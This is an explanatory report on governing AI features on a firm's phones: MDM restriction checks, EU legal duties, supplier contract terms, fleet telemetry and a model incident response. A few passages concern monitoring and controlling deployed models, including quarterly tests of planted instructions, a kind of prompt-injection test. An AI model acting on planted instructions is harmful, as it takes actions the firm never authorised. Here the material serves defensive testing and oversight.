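A device's settings are not a reliable guide to which AI features will work. In *Executive Summary*, tonyyo11 explains that users of Macs with macOS 15 could turn on Apple Intelligence even though their employer had blocked its features. The setting appeared to work, but the features stayed off. Ladchartabi warns that iPhone users may also still see settings for blocked features.

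Wrongly assuming that an AI feature is off is more dangerous than wrongly assuming it is on. *Siri shows contextual and “Siri AI” behaviour independently of Apple Intelligence activation* describes newer Siri behavior on a phone running a preliminary version of iOS 27, where Apple Intelligence wasn't active. This is one person's report about unfinished software, but it is a reason to test the assistant itself.

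The firm should check the policy in the management console, the policy on the phone, and the feature's behavior. The Defense Department's procedure for Image Wand, given in STIGAView's *Apple iOS/iPadOS 26 must disable Apple Intelligence feature*, covers the first two. The inspector confirms the setting in the console, then goes to Settings > General > VPN & Device Management on the phone and looks for "Image Wand not allowed" under the profile's restrictions. An unsupervised phone automatically fails the check.

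The department's ChatGPT rule for iOS 26 requires a check only in the console. The iOS 18 version in STIGAView also required inspectors to confirm on the phone that the ChatGPT setting was grayed out. The firm should keep the phone check. It should also look for the newer declarative setting, because the iOS 26 rule names the older restrictions that Apple has since deprecated.

A compliance report can also give false assurance. The security scanner Nessus includes the ChatGPT rule, but Tenable's *AIOS-26-015400* notes that Nessus "has not performed this check". An auditor who sees the rule in a report still needs to know who tested it.

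To test whether the restriction works, the firm needs two phones with the same hardware, system version and region, only one of which has the restriction. The feature should work on the unrestricted phone and fail on the other. Without the comparison, a tester might credit the policy for blocking a feature that Apple hasn't released in that country.

| Setting | Test with invented data |
|---|---|
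| Screen reading blocked | Open a work order with a fake alarm code and ask the assistant what is on the screen |
| Agents blocked | Ask the assistant to open the firm's app and find tomorrow's first job |
| AICore disabled | Record a short conversation and ask Recorder for a summary |
| ChatGPT limited to the company workspace | Try a request without signing in, then with a personal account |
| Samsung AI limited to the device | Use a cloud-only feature, then check the phone's network traffic while using a permitted one |

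Turning off the network isn't enough for the Samsung test, because a feature that works in airplane mode can run locally but might still contact a server when connected.

The firm should run these tests on every combination of hardware and system version, then check a random sample of phones for enrollment errors. If a setting has failed on 5% of phones, a sample of 10 has only a 40% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Phones with Apple's latest systems can now also report their enrollment type automatically (Apple, 2026), which should help the firm find incorrectly enrolled company iPhones.

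## Supplier contracts and legal duties

A phone that passes these tests today may fail them after the vendor's next update. The law and the buyer's written agreements determine whether the vendor must announce a new AI feature, fix a flaw or report a leak. The duties are spread across the companies that made the model, the app and the device, and the firm as employer.

Three EU laws matter most. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products, the AI Act regulates AI according to its risks, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. In this example, some of the invented firm's technicians and cameras are in the EU.

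### Who holds which role

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The firm is therefore both provider and deployer of its field-service app, even though it does not sell the app.

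By contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act's duties fall mainly on manufacturers that place products on the EU market. The Act does not cover software that a company's IT team develops only for internal use, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. The firm should ask a lawyer again before it licenses the app to another repair company or offers it to subcontractors through a public app store.

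| Role | Field-service app | Built-in phone assistant | Depot camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (Cyber Resilience Act) | Probably nobody while the app stays in-house | Apple, or the Android phone maker and Google for its own apps | Camera maker |
| Provider (AI Act) | The firm | Apple, Google or the phone maker | Usually the camera maker |
| Deployer (AI Act) | The firm | The firm, for work use | The firm |
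| Controller (GDPR) | The firm | The firm for work data; perhaps also the vendor for data it keeps | The firm |

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often more complex than the AI Act's roles. This table, for example, has no row for a contractor who trains an adapter for the firm's model. The publisher of the base model may have legal duties, but the firm is still responsible for the app. A contract can require a supplier to compensate the firm for a failure, but it usually can't transfer the firm's legal duties.

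### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Only part of the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies in December 2026. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since September 11, 2026, and the main obligations start on December 11, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The reporting duty belongs to the manufacturer, so NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) could needlessly alarm a company that merely uses cameras when it states that "all entities" must now report.

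From December 2027, manufacturers must also design products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period. agentlab-fun.pages.dev's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists five years as the minimum support period, but Article 13 of the Act allows a shorter one for products that people are likely to use for less time.

Identical devices in a single order can face different legal requirements. Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that each physical device counts as placed on the market on its own date. Suppose a supplier places 300 cameras on the market in November 2027 and 200 identical ones in January 2028, after the law's main requirements take effect. Only the 200 have to meet those requirements from the start, so a buyer should make the supplier promise the same support for all 500.

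A support period can also be shorter than it sounds. If a camera's five years of support start when the manufacturer sells it to a distributor, and the camera then sits in a warehouse for 18 months, the firm gets three and a half years of updates. A contract should therefore state the date support ends.

For hybrid products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover the server as well as the device. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, the Commission's test counts remote processing as part of the product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design. A camera maker's own video-analysis server would probably meet this test. An unrelated company's cloud service probably wouldn't, so the buyer needs separate security terms for it.

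A more serious gap for AI is that the law deals only with cybersecurity. If poor training leads a model to tell a technician to touch a live wire, there may be no vulnerability and no attacker, so the manufacturer may have nothing to patch or report under this law. The buyer therefore has to cover wrong answers in the contract.

### What the AI Act requires now, and what the EU postponed

Compliance guides written before July 2026 may give the wrong dates for the EU AI Act. That month the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

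| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules then in force |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking of generated content by certain systems already on the market before August; bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as managing workers |
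| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

The December 2026 deadline may already affect the firm. The marking rule, Article 50(2), covers providers of systems that generate text as well as images, with an exception for assistive functions such as standard editing. An app that writes repair advice might not fit the exception. The firm should get legal advice now, since the postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't change this deadline.

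### An app is not high-risk because it runs on a phone

AI can be "high-risk" in the legal sense because of its role in the safety of a regulated product, or because its purpose falls within one of eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists these areas, which include employment, education and critical infrastructure. The classification does not depend on whether the AI runs on employees' phones or keeps its data there, and the same model can be high-risk in one app but not in another on the same phone.

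The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents help define a tool's intended purpose. A provider that advertises a tool for "identifying your weakest technicians" can't easily claim later that the tool only organizes notes.

If the firm's app summarizes repair notes so that the next technician knows which boiler part a colleague replaced, that use is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, describes a courier company whose AI alerts an employee when a parcel goes off route. The Commission puts that system outside the employment category because it supports workers instead of evaluating them, and any monitoring is incidental.

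Suppose the firm uses the same notes to score technicians on speed and repeat visits, and managers use the scores to decide who gets promoted. This use is high-risk because Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. In a similar example from the European Commission, a law firm scores its associates on billed hours and how quickly they answer emails, then allocates work by score.

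The Act has exceptions for some minor tasks in sensitive areas, such as a system that only arranges existing attendance records into a monthly report. The scoring tool can't qualify because it profiles individual workers, which rules out the exceptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The firm should therefore keep a written explanation of both classifications and check them against the final guidelines.

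The summarizer could become the scoring tool without any change to the model. A manager might ask it which technicians' notes mention the most return visits, then start using the answer in appraisals. The firm should forbid this use in the app's instructions and keep technicians' names out of the summarizer's input.

The legal category also differs from the firm's own risk tiers. The firm classes the app as safety-critical in its inventory, but advising technicians on ordinary building repairs probably isn't a high-risk purpose under the Act. The firm still needs the power-off steps and the 72-hour license.

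### What the scoring tool would require

If the firm went ahead, it would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer from December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The firm must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers about the tool before using it. If the firm has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the market surveillance authority.

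Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Storage is cheap, since six months of logs from 10,000 phones take up about 50 GB if each phone records twenty 2 KB entries per working day. Collecting the logs before a phone is lost or wiped is harder, so the app would have to upload them whenever it connects.

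As a provider, the firm would have to assess the tool against the Act's requirements before using it and then monitor it while it is in use. A later change that affects compliance can count as a "substantial modification", unless the firm planned for it in the original assessment. A firm that replaces its model every three months should therefore describe in that assessment what future releases may change and which tests they must pass.

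The firm could take on the provider's duties even if it bought the tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general-purpose assistant to score staff would be such a change of purpose. The original provider would normally have to give the firm technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but not if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

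A provider of high-risk AI also needs a written agreement with whoever supplies its model or components. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If the firm built the scoring tool on a model downloaded from a public website, it might need an agreement with a publisher it has no relationship with. The firm should settle this before development starts.

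The firm has little reason to put a scoring tool on phones, because managers don't need it in basements and technicians could tamper with their own copies.

### Gates and the machinery rules

Some products have their own safety laws, which can replace much of the AI Act. One such law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which affects the firm's automatic gates. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how the July amendments moved this regulation to a different list in the AI Act. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by laws on that list, so the requirements for machinery come mainly from machinery law.

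Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine can become its legal manufacturer. Substantial modifications include digital changes that the original manufacturer didn't plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. Connecting a depot camera to the motor of an existing gate may be such a change. The firm would do better to buy the gate, camera and pressure strip from one supplier that certifies them together, or to have an engineer assess the combination before anyone turns it on.

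### Personal data that never leaves the phone

The GDPR applies to local processing too. If the firm's app summarizes a customer's email on a technician's phone, the firm is the controller because it decides why and how the app uses the data. This is also true on the 3,000 personal phones, because the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities doesn't cover repairing a customer's boiler for an employer.

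When software processes personal data locally, its supplier may never receive that data. Such a supplier is generally not a processor, the GDPR's term for a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. If the supplier receives prompts or crash reports containing personal data in order to provide its service to the firm, it becomes a processor, and the firm needs a data processing agreement. If the supplier also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its models, it is probably a controller for that use, and the firm needs a legal basis for sharing the data.

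Customers can ask for a copy of their data or, in many cases, for its deletion, and the firm normally has a month to respond. It can meet these requests only if it knows which phones hold the data. The leaders' rule that customer data may go only on phones the firm can erase therefore helps the firm comply with the law, as well as protecting the data if a phone is stolen.

The scoring tool would probably need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so a score shouldn't automatically cut a technician's pay.

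### Reporting deadlines

A single incident can trigger several reporting deadlines. The deadlines for manufacturers come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The last row gives the deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, which don't apply to the scoring tool until December 2027.

| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product | Manufacturer | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |
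| Severe incident affecting a product's security | Manufacturer | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Personal data breach | Controller | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Serious incident involving high-risk AI | Provider; the deployer must inform the provider immediately | Generally 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

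In November 2025 the Commission proposed lengthening the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to breaches that pose a high risk to people. The firm should check whether that change has become law before relying on the longer period.

Manufacturers report through one website, the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the early warning needs only to say that a reportable event has occurred and name the EU countries where the product is available. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but the timing depends on the risk, so a customer can't count on hearing within 24 hours.

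Suppose criminals use a flaw in the depot cameras to watch staff arrive and leave. The camera maker learns of this on Monday and reports it to the authorities on Tuesday, but doesn't tell the firm until the following Monday. The firm's 72 hours to report the breach would probably start when it learns of the breach, so the firm may have broken no rule, but criminals will have watched its staff for a week. A contract that requires notice within 24 hours would let the firm disconnect the cameras on Tuesday.

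### Terms to ask for

The firm can negotiate with the supplier of its cameras or a specialized app, but it has far less influence over Apple, Google or a large phone maker, which sell the same product to millions of customers. The time limits in the table are suggestions, and the strictest belong in contracts for safety-critical products.

| Term | What to ask of a smaller supplier | What to do with a large platform |
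|---|---|---|
| New AI features | 30 days' notice, with each feature off until the firm enables it | Read the release notes, test preliminary versions and block new features by default |
| Version records | A model bill of materials and a hash for every release | Record the device model and system build |
| Support period | An end date for each device, at least as late as its planned retirement | Buy models with a published end date for updates |
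| Fixes | A workaround in 3 days and a fix in 14 for a dangerous fault | Prepare to turn the feature off and use a substitute |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete | Subscribe to security bulletins and check the terms of work accounts |
| Testing | Results for the exact compressed file that ships | Run the firm's own questions on each supported phone |
| Exit | Deletion of the firm's data, including logs and backups, with written confirmation | Set short retention periods and export anything needed before closing accounts |

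The contract should define a fault as any repeatable answer or action that could cause serious harm. Otherwise, a supplier can truthfully reply that its software is working as designed and has no security flaw. The deadline for a fix should start when the supplier learns of the fault, and the firm should be able to withhold payment or leave the contract if the supplier misses it. A price reduction is little help if, for example, faulty cameras leave the firm with a gate it can't safely use.

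A claim that the supplier "tested the model" is too vague, because compression can change how a model behaves. The supplier's test report should give the hash of the tested file, the number of questions, and the failures in each category. The firm can then check that the file it receives has the same hash. A supplier may refuse to reveal its full set of questions, partly because publishing them would make the test easier to game. In that case, the firm can ask the supplier to run 200 of the firm's own questions.

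When a contract ends, the firm may have deletion duties as well as the supplier. A model's licensor, for example, may require the firm to delete every copy. The firm can't honestly promise this, because some phones never reconnect. It can promise that the app will stop the model within 72 hours, delete the file from every phone that connects, and list the phones it couldn't reach. If the licensor insists on more, the firm shouldn't put the model on phones.

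The firm can influence the large platforms mostly through what it buys and which features it allows. It is unlikely to obtain a frozen version of a built-in model, its own repair deadlines or individual notice before each new feature. It can still release system updates in stages and repeat its tests between stages. An urgent security fix shouldn't wait for a full set of AI tests, so the firm may have to block a new AI feature and install the update the same day.

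A reseller may agree to terms that Apple or Google won't, such as replacing a phone if its maker ends support before the promised date. But a reseller can't correct their models, so a promise to do so would be worthless. If a use depends on a fixed model version or guaranteed notice of changes, the firm should run its own model or buy from a supplier that will sign those terms.

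## Monitoring the fleet and responding to incidents

A firm that runs its own model has no vendor to warn it about faults, so it has to find them itself. Its engineers usually can't read the questions and answers on technicians' phones, and they might not recognize a wrong answer if they could. *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023) points out that the operators of such models have no "ground truth" about accuracy, because users don't label their data. The invented firm's technicians learn whether a repair worked, but nobody connects that result to what the app advised.

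### What each device should report

Telemetry is the set of measurements that a device sends back automatically. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists five kinds for edge AI.

| Signal | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Device state, such as system version and patch date | Phones that are out of date or no longer enrolled | An attack on a fully patched phone |
| Firmware and model hashes | A withdrawn, altered or unapproved file | A model that was already faulty when the firm approved it |
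| Attestation results | A modified operating system | Bad answers, and anything that happens after the check |
| Sensor health | A dirty, blocked or broken camera | A working camera pointed at a misleading pattern |
| Inference statistics, such as the number of requests, response times and confidence | A sudden change across many phones | A rare dangerous answer, or a wrong answer given with high confidence |

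Inference statistics are most useful when the firm compares groups of phones. If refusals fall from 2% to 0.5% on Android after an update but stay the same on iPhones, the Android file's compression is a likely cause. The app can also run ten fixed questions through the model whenever it loads a new file, and compare the answers with those the firm recorded before release. Differences could reveal a type of phone on which the file runs incorrectly.

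Malicious software that controls a phone or camera can send false reports, so the firm should compare those reports with records that the device can't change. For example, the server records how many work orders each phone has downloaded. A depot camera's report of no vans on a Monday morning is suspicious if the gate opened 40 times.

For built-in assistants, the firm gets the device's state and very little else, so it depends on its own tests of sample phones.

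### Logs that wait for a connection

A technician may work for days without a signal, so the Canadian Centre recommends that devices sign their logs, store them and send them later. In a simple design, the app numbers each log entry, adds a hash of the previous entry and signs the result with a key in the phone's security hardware. If someone edits or deletes entry 57, the hash in entry 58 no longer matches the entry before it.

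Someone could still delete the newest entries before the phone reconnects, unless the hardware also keeps a counter that nobody can roll back. An attacker who controls the app can also have it sign false entries. If the phone is lost or destroyed, any entries stored only on it are lost too.

Late logs also distort the first results after a release. Technicians with a good signal send reports on the first day, while technicians in basements, who depend most on the model, send theirs last. The firm should therefore record both when an event happened and when the report arrived, and wait several days before concluding that a release is working well.

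A missing report can also be a warning, but a phone that doesn't report for one day is probably offline. If 0.1% of technicians go more than seven days without connecting in a typical week, a weekly list of those technicians would have about ten new names, and someone could call them all in a morning.

### Monitoring without collecting the prompts

Security teams generally want more than this. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), calls for organizations to log the full text of every prompt and answer. A model may answer the same question differently the next time, so investigators need the original output to reconstruct what happened.

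For phones, such a log would recreate the exposure that local processing was meant to avoid. Within a year, it would hold about 50 million questions, some with customers' names and alarm codes. A thief would need to break into only one database instead of thousands of phones. CoSAI calls for privacy controls on prompt logs, but the firm can avoid most of the problem by not collecting the text.

| Method | What leaves the phone | Main weakness |
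|---|---|---|
| Counts | Numbers of requests, refusals and errors | Can't show what went wrong; may reveal how much each person works |
| Aggregates with added noise | Totals that hide any one contribution | Can't identify a single faulty phone |
| Sampling with consent | Some full questions and answers | Misses rare faults; customers haven't consented |
| Local checks | The result of a test that ran on the phone | Finds only what the test's designers anticipated |

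Differential privacy can protect the aggregates. Its random noise can go in on each phone or once on the server, and this makes a large difference to accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, with a standard type of noise and a privacy setting called ε (a smaller ε means more noise), the typical error in the total is:

noise added on each phone: √(2 × number of phones) ÷ ε

noise added once on the server: √2 ÷ ε

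Suppose 300 of 10,000 phones have a problem and ε = 1. With noise added on each phone, the typical error is about 141, so the reported total would usually fall between 23 and 577. With noise added on the server, the typical error is about 1.4, and the total would usually fall between 297 and 303.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for edge AI, adds the noise on the device, never records the text of questions or answers, and sends reports only in batches of at least 1,000. If one phone had to fill a batch by itself with one report per question, a technician who asks 20 questions a day would need 50 working days to fill it, which is far too slow for reporting a safety fault.

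Adding noise on the server gives more accurate results, but users have to trust the server with their raw data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reduces the need for that trust. Each device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service inside a TEE on the server gives the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in TEEs. A small language model can then sort each text by topic, and the system releases only noisy totals. Google has used the system to learn what people record in its Recorder app, and outsiders can inspect the software.

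Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the timing and size of encrypted data might still leak information, and that nobody can verify when Google deletes the uploads. The mathematical guarantee covers each upload separately, so it is weaker for someone who uploads every day. A repair firm is unlikely to build anything like this, but it could ask a large supplier whether the supplier does.

Sampling lets an engineer read real answers, but it finds only common faults. If one answer in a million is dangerous and engineers read 200 a day, finding one would take an average of 5,000 working days, or about 20 years. Technicians may also feel unable to refuse when their employer asks to read their questions and the answers, and they can't consent for a customer named in a question.

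The firm could therefore separate its security reports from its reports on the model's quality. Hashes and attestation results have to identify the phone, but they contain no text. The firm can group counts of refusals and errors by release and phone model, without technicians' names, so that managers can't use the counts in appraisals. A check on the phone can count answers about wiring that don't mention shutting off the power.

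The app should also have a button for reporting a bad answer, and should show the technician the text before sending it. On phones that the firm can erase, the app could keep the last few days of questions and answers, encrypted, so that a technician can report one later. On other phones, the technician has to report a bad answer before closing the app.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if the problem is rare. Suppose attackers have compromised 10 of the firm's 10,000 devices. The detector catches 95% of compromised devices and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones:

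10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts

9,990 × 0.01 = about 100 false alerts

Only about 9% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, a single check of the fleet creates more than 36 hours of work. With so many false alerts, analysts will soon start closing them without investigating.

Catching more of the compromised devices barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the detector found 97.5% of compromised devices, that share would still be about 9%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

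The firm could also require a second warning sign before it acts. If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about nine real alerts and one false one remain, and the firm would miss one of the ten compromised devices. But the mistakes may well be related, since a new system version could make the same healthy phones fail both tests.

The response should depend on how reliable the alert is. A model hash that isn't on the approved list is rarely a false alarm, so the app can stop that model automatically. An unusual number of questions might only mean a busy day, so it justifies only a second check. The Canadian Centre similarly says that failed integrity checks should trigger immediate action, while people review minor anomalies later.

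### Checking a phone before giving it secrets

The firm can also use telemetry to decide what a phone receives. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends verifying a device before releasing weights, keys or data to it. Verification requires evidence that the device is running trusted software, which attestation can provide, and that the model and its related files came from a trusted build process. Both kinds of evidence are necessary because either the phone or the model can be compromised while the other is intact.

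In Microsoft's design, the device receives these secrets only for a limited time and has to keep proving that it is still in an approved condition, or it loses them. The firm's 72-hour license already works similarly. Before renewing the license, the server could check the phone's attestation, patch date and model hash. If the phone fails these checks, the server would withhold both the license and customer records.

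This gate should use only checks that are rarely wrong. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would lock out about 100 technicians each time it checked the whole fleet. The help desk also needs a way to grant a temporary exception.

For offline phones, Microsoft recommends enforcing the rules on the phone itself and postponing risky operations if the phone's hardware can't protect the secrets or supply acceptable evidence. The firm could let a technician download building codes only for the next day's jobs and have the app delete them that night, even without a signal. Microsoft's post describes a design but gives no test results.

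### The state of AI incident response

In November 2026, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop. The report identifies future work that includes better monitoring and evidence collection, sharing incident information, and updating SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response. The current edition, NIST (2025), treats incident response as part of an organization's wider risk management, so the firm can use it until the update is published.

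Abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) explain some of these gaps. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike says that AI infrastructure is often not logged. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argues that AI incidents need the usual planning cycle rather than a new discipline, but warns that a gradual change in a model's behavior may not trigger ordinary alerts. He adds that the engineers who understand the model may never have helped respond to an incident.

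Monitoring methods are also unsettled. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on them. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer, writes in *Thought for the week* that few organizations have updated their response plans for AI, though this is an impression and not a survey finding.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. The firm often won't know at first which kind it is facing. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's chatbots, and secret attacks rarely reach the news. Still, the firm should expect an ordinary mistake, but save the evidence it would need if the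 incident turns out to be an attack.

### A dangerous answer from release 14

At 10:10 on a Tuesday, a technician reports that release 14 of the firm's model generated advice that a common boiler's control panel can be opened with the power on. The app's fixed safety steps require turning the power off first, but a hurried colleague might follow the model's advice instead.

| Step | Who decides | The decision |
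|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Duty officer | Whether the report is credible enough to act on |
| Find affected versions | Head of product | Which releases and phones to treat as affected |
| Restrict | Duty officer | Whether to stop the model everywhere |
| Preserve evidence | Duty officer; privacy officer for customer data | What to keep, and who may read it |
| Recall or replace | Head of product | Whether to return to the old model or correct the new one |
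| Notify | Head of field operations for safety; privacy officer for data breaches | Whom to tell, and when |
| Review the register | Head of field operations; chief operating officer if the risk exceeds the tolerance | Whether the firm can still accept the risk |

The duty officer asks for the exact question, the answer and the phone model, then tries the question on a matching test phone. One correct answer is weak evidence that the model is working properly, because the fault may be intermittent. If it appears in 10% of attempts, ten attempts have a 65% chance of showing it and thirty have a 96% chance. Since this fault could kill someone, the duty officer should stop the model before finishing the tests.

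Meanwhile, the product team tests the iPhone and Android files separately and also tests release 13. It uses the model bill of materials to see which other releases share the same training data. The latest hash reports show release 14 on 9,400 phones and release 13 on 350. The other 250 phones haven't reported for a week, so the head of product treats them as affected.

The duty officer sends the stop message, and offline copies stop when their licenses expire. CoSAI recommends that the person in charge consult legal staff about taking a model offline, but the firm shouldn't wait for a lawyer while technicians are opening boilers. It can inform the lawyers at the same time.

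CoSAI also recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, which would cause another dangerous delay. The firm can stop the model right away and still keep the evidence if the stop message disables the model without deleting it or its logs. The firm already has the released file, and the app can suspend the automatic deletion of saved questions. The duty officer asks the technician to leave the phone unchanged and send the conversation. If the phone is personal, the technician can refuse, so the duty officer should at least ask for a screenshot.

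By the afternoon, the head of product has to choose between reissuing release 13's model under a new number and correcting release 14. Reissuing the older model is usually quicker, as long as it passes the same boiler questions. A correction can cause another incident, and Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, lists responses to earlier incidents among the points where an AI system can go wrong. The firm should therefore rerun all its release tests, and two people have to approve turning the model back on.

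The head of field operations immediately gives technicians a one-sentence instruction to shut off the power, whatever the app said. The firm can use its job records to find everyone who has worked on that boiler since release 14 came out, and then check those boilers. It doesn't need anyone's prompts to do this. The lawyers check whether any reporting deadline applies, and if the fault came from the public base model, the firm should tell the model's publisher. SecurityWeek describes draft guidelines from August 2026 that would let companies confidentially share their findings from incidents involving AI agents.

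CoSAI suggests holding the review within two weeks. The head of field operations then updates the risk's likelihood in the register and gives each correction an owner and a date. If the team concludes that its tests can't reliably catch this kind of answer, the remaining risk may exceed the tolerance. The chief operating officer must then decide whether the app may give electrical advice at all.

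The firm should rehearse this procedure with the model's engineers before an incident. CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises. In at least one exercise each year, the firm should send a real stop message to a few hundred phones, because a tabletop discussion won't show whether the message works.

### Five indicators for leaders

Security reports often give leaders the number of attacks blocked, which is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 40,000 work orders arrive in a day, two of them malicious. A filter catches one of the two and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate orders, so the report shows about 401 "threats blocked". If the filter wrongly blocked 2% instead, the figure would rise to about 801. The firm would appear twice as well protected, although the same malicious order would get through and twice as many customers would be waiting for a repair.

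The number can also rise because attackers are trying harder, or fall because they have found a way around the filter. Leaders need figures that show what got through or how much of the fleet the firm can still control. The invented firm could start with these five figures.

| Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of phones that reported an approved model in the past seven days | Below 95% | Head of mobile management traces the missing phones; no new release until the share recovers |
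| Phones still able to run a withdrawn model 72 hours after a recall or drill | 1 | Head of product halts releases until someone finds and fixes the cause |
| Confirmed dangerous answers from a released model | 1 | Duty officer stops the model; head of field operations reports to the chief operating officer |
| Planted instructions that cause an unwanted action, out of 100 tests each quarter | 1 | Head of product removes the permission that allowed it |
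| Phones that hold customer data the firm can't erase | 1 | Privacy officer cuts off their access to records that day and checks whether the firm must report a breach |

The 95% threshold is a starting point, which the firm should adjust once it knows how many phones normally don't report. An offline phone can't confirm that its AI model has stopped. For the 72-hour limit, the firm can count that model as stopped only if its license has expired and tests show that expiry works on that type of phone.

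Counts of zero also need careful interpretation. No successes in 100 planted attacks is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. A quarter with no reported dangerous answers may mean that the model is safe or that technicians have stopped reporting problems, so leaders should also ask how many reports of any kind came in. Once a year, the firm can put an unapproved model on a test phone without telling the monitoring team and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.
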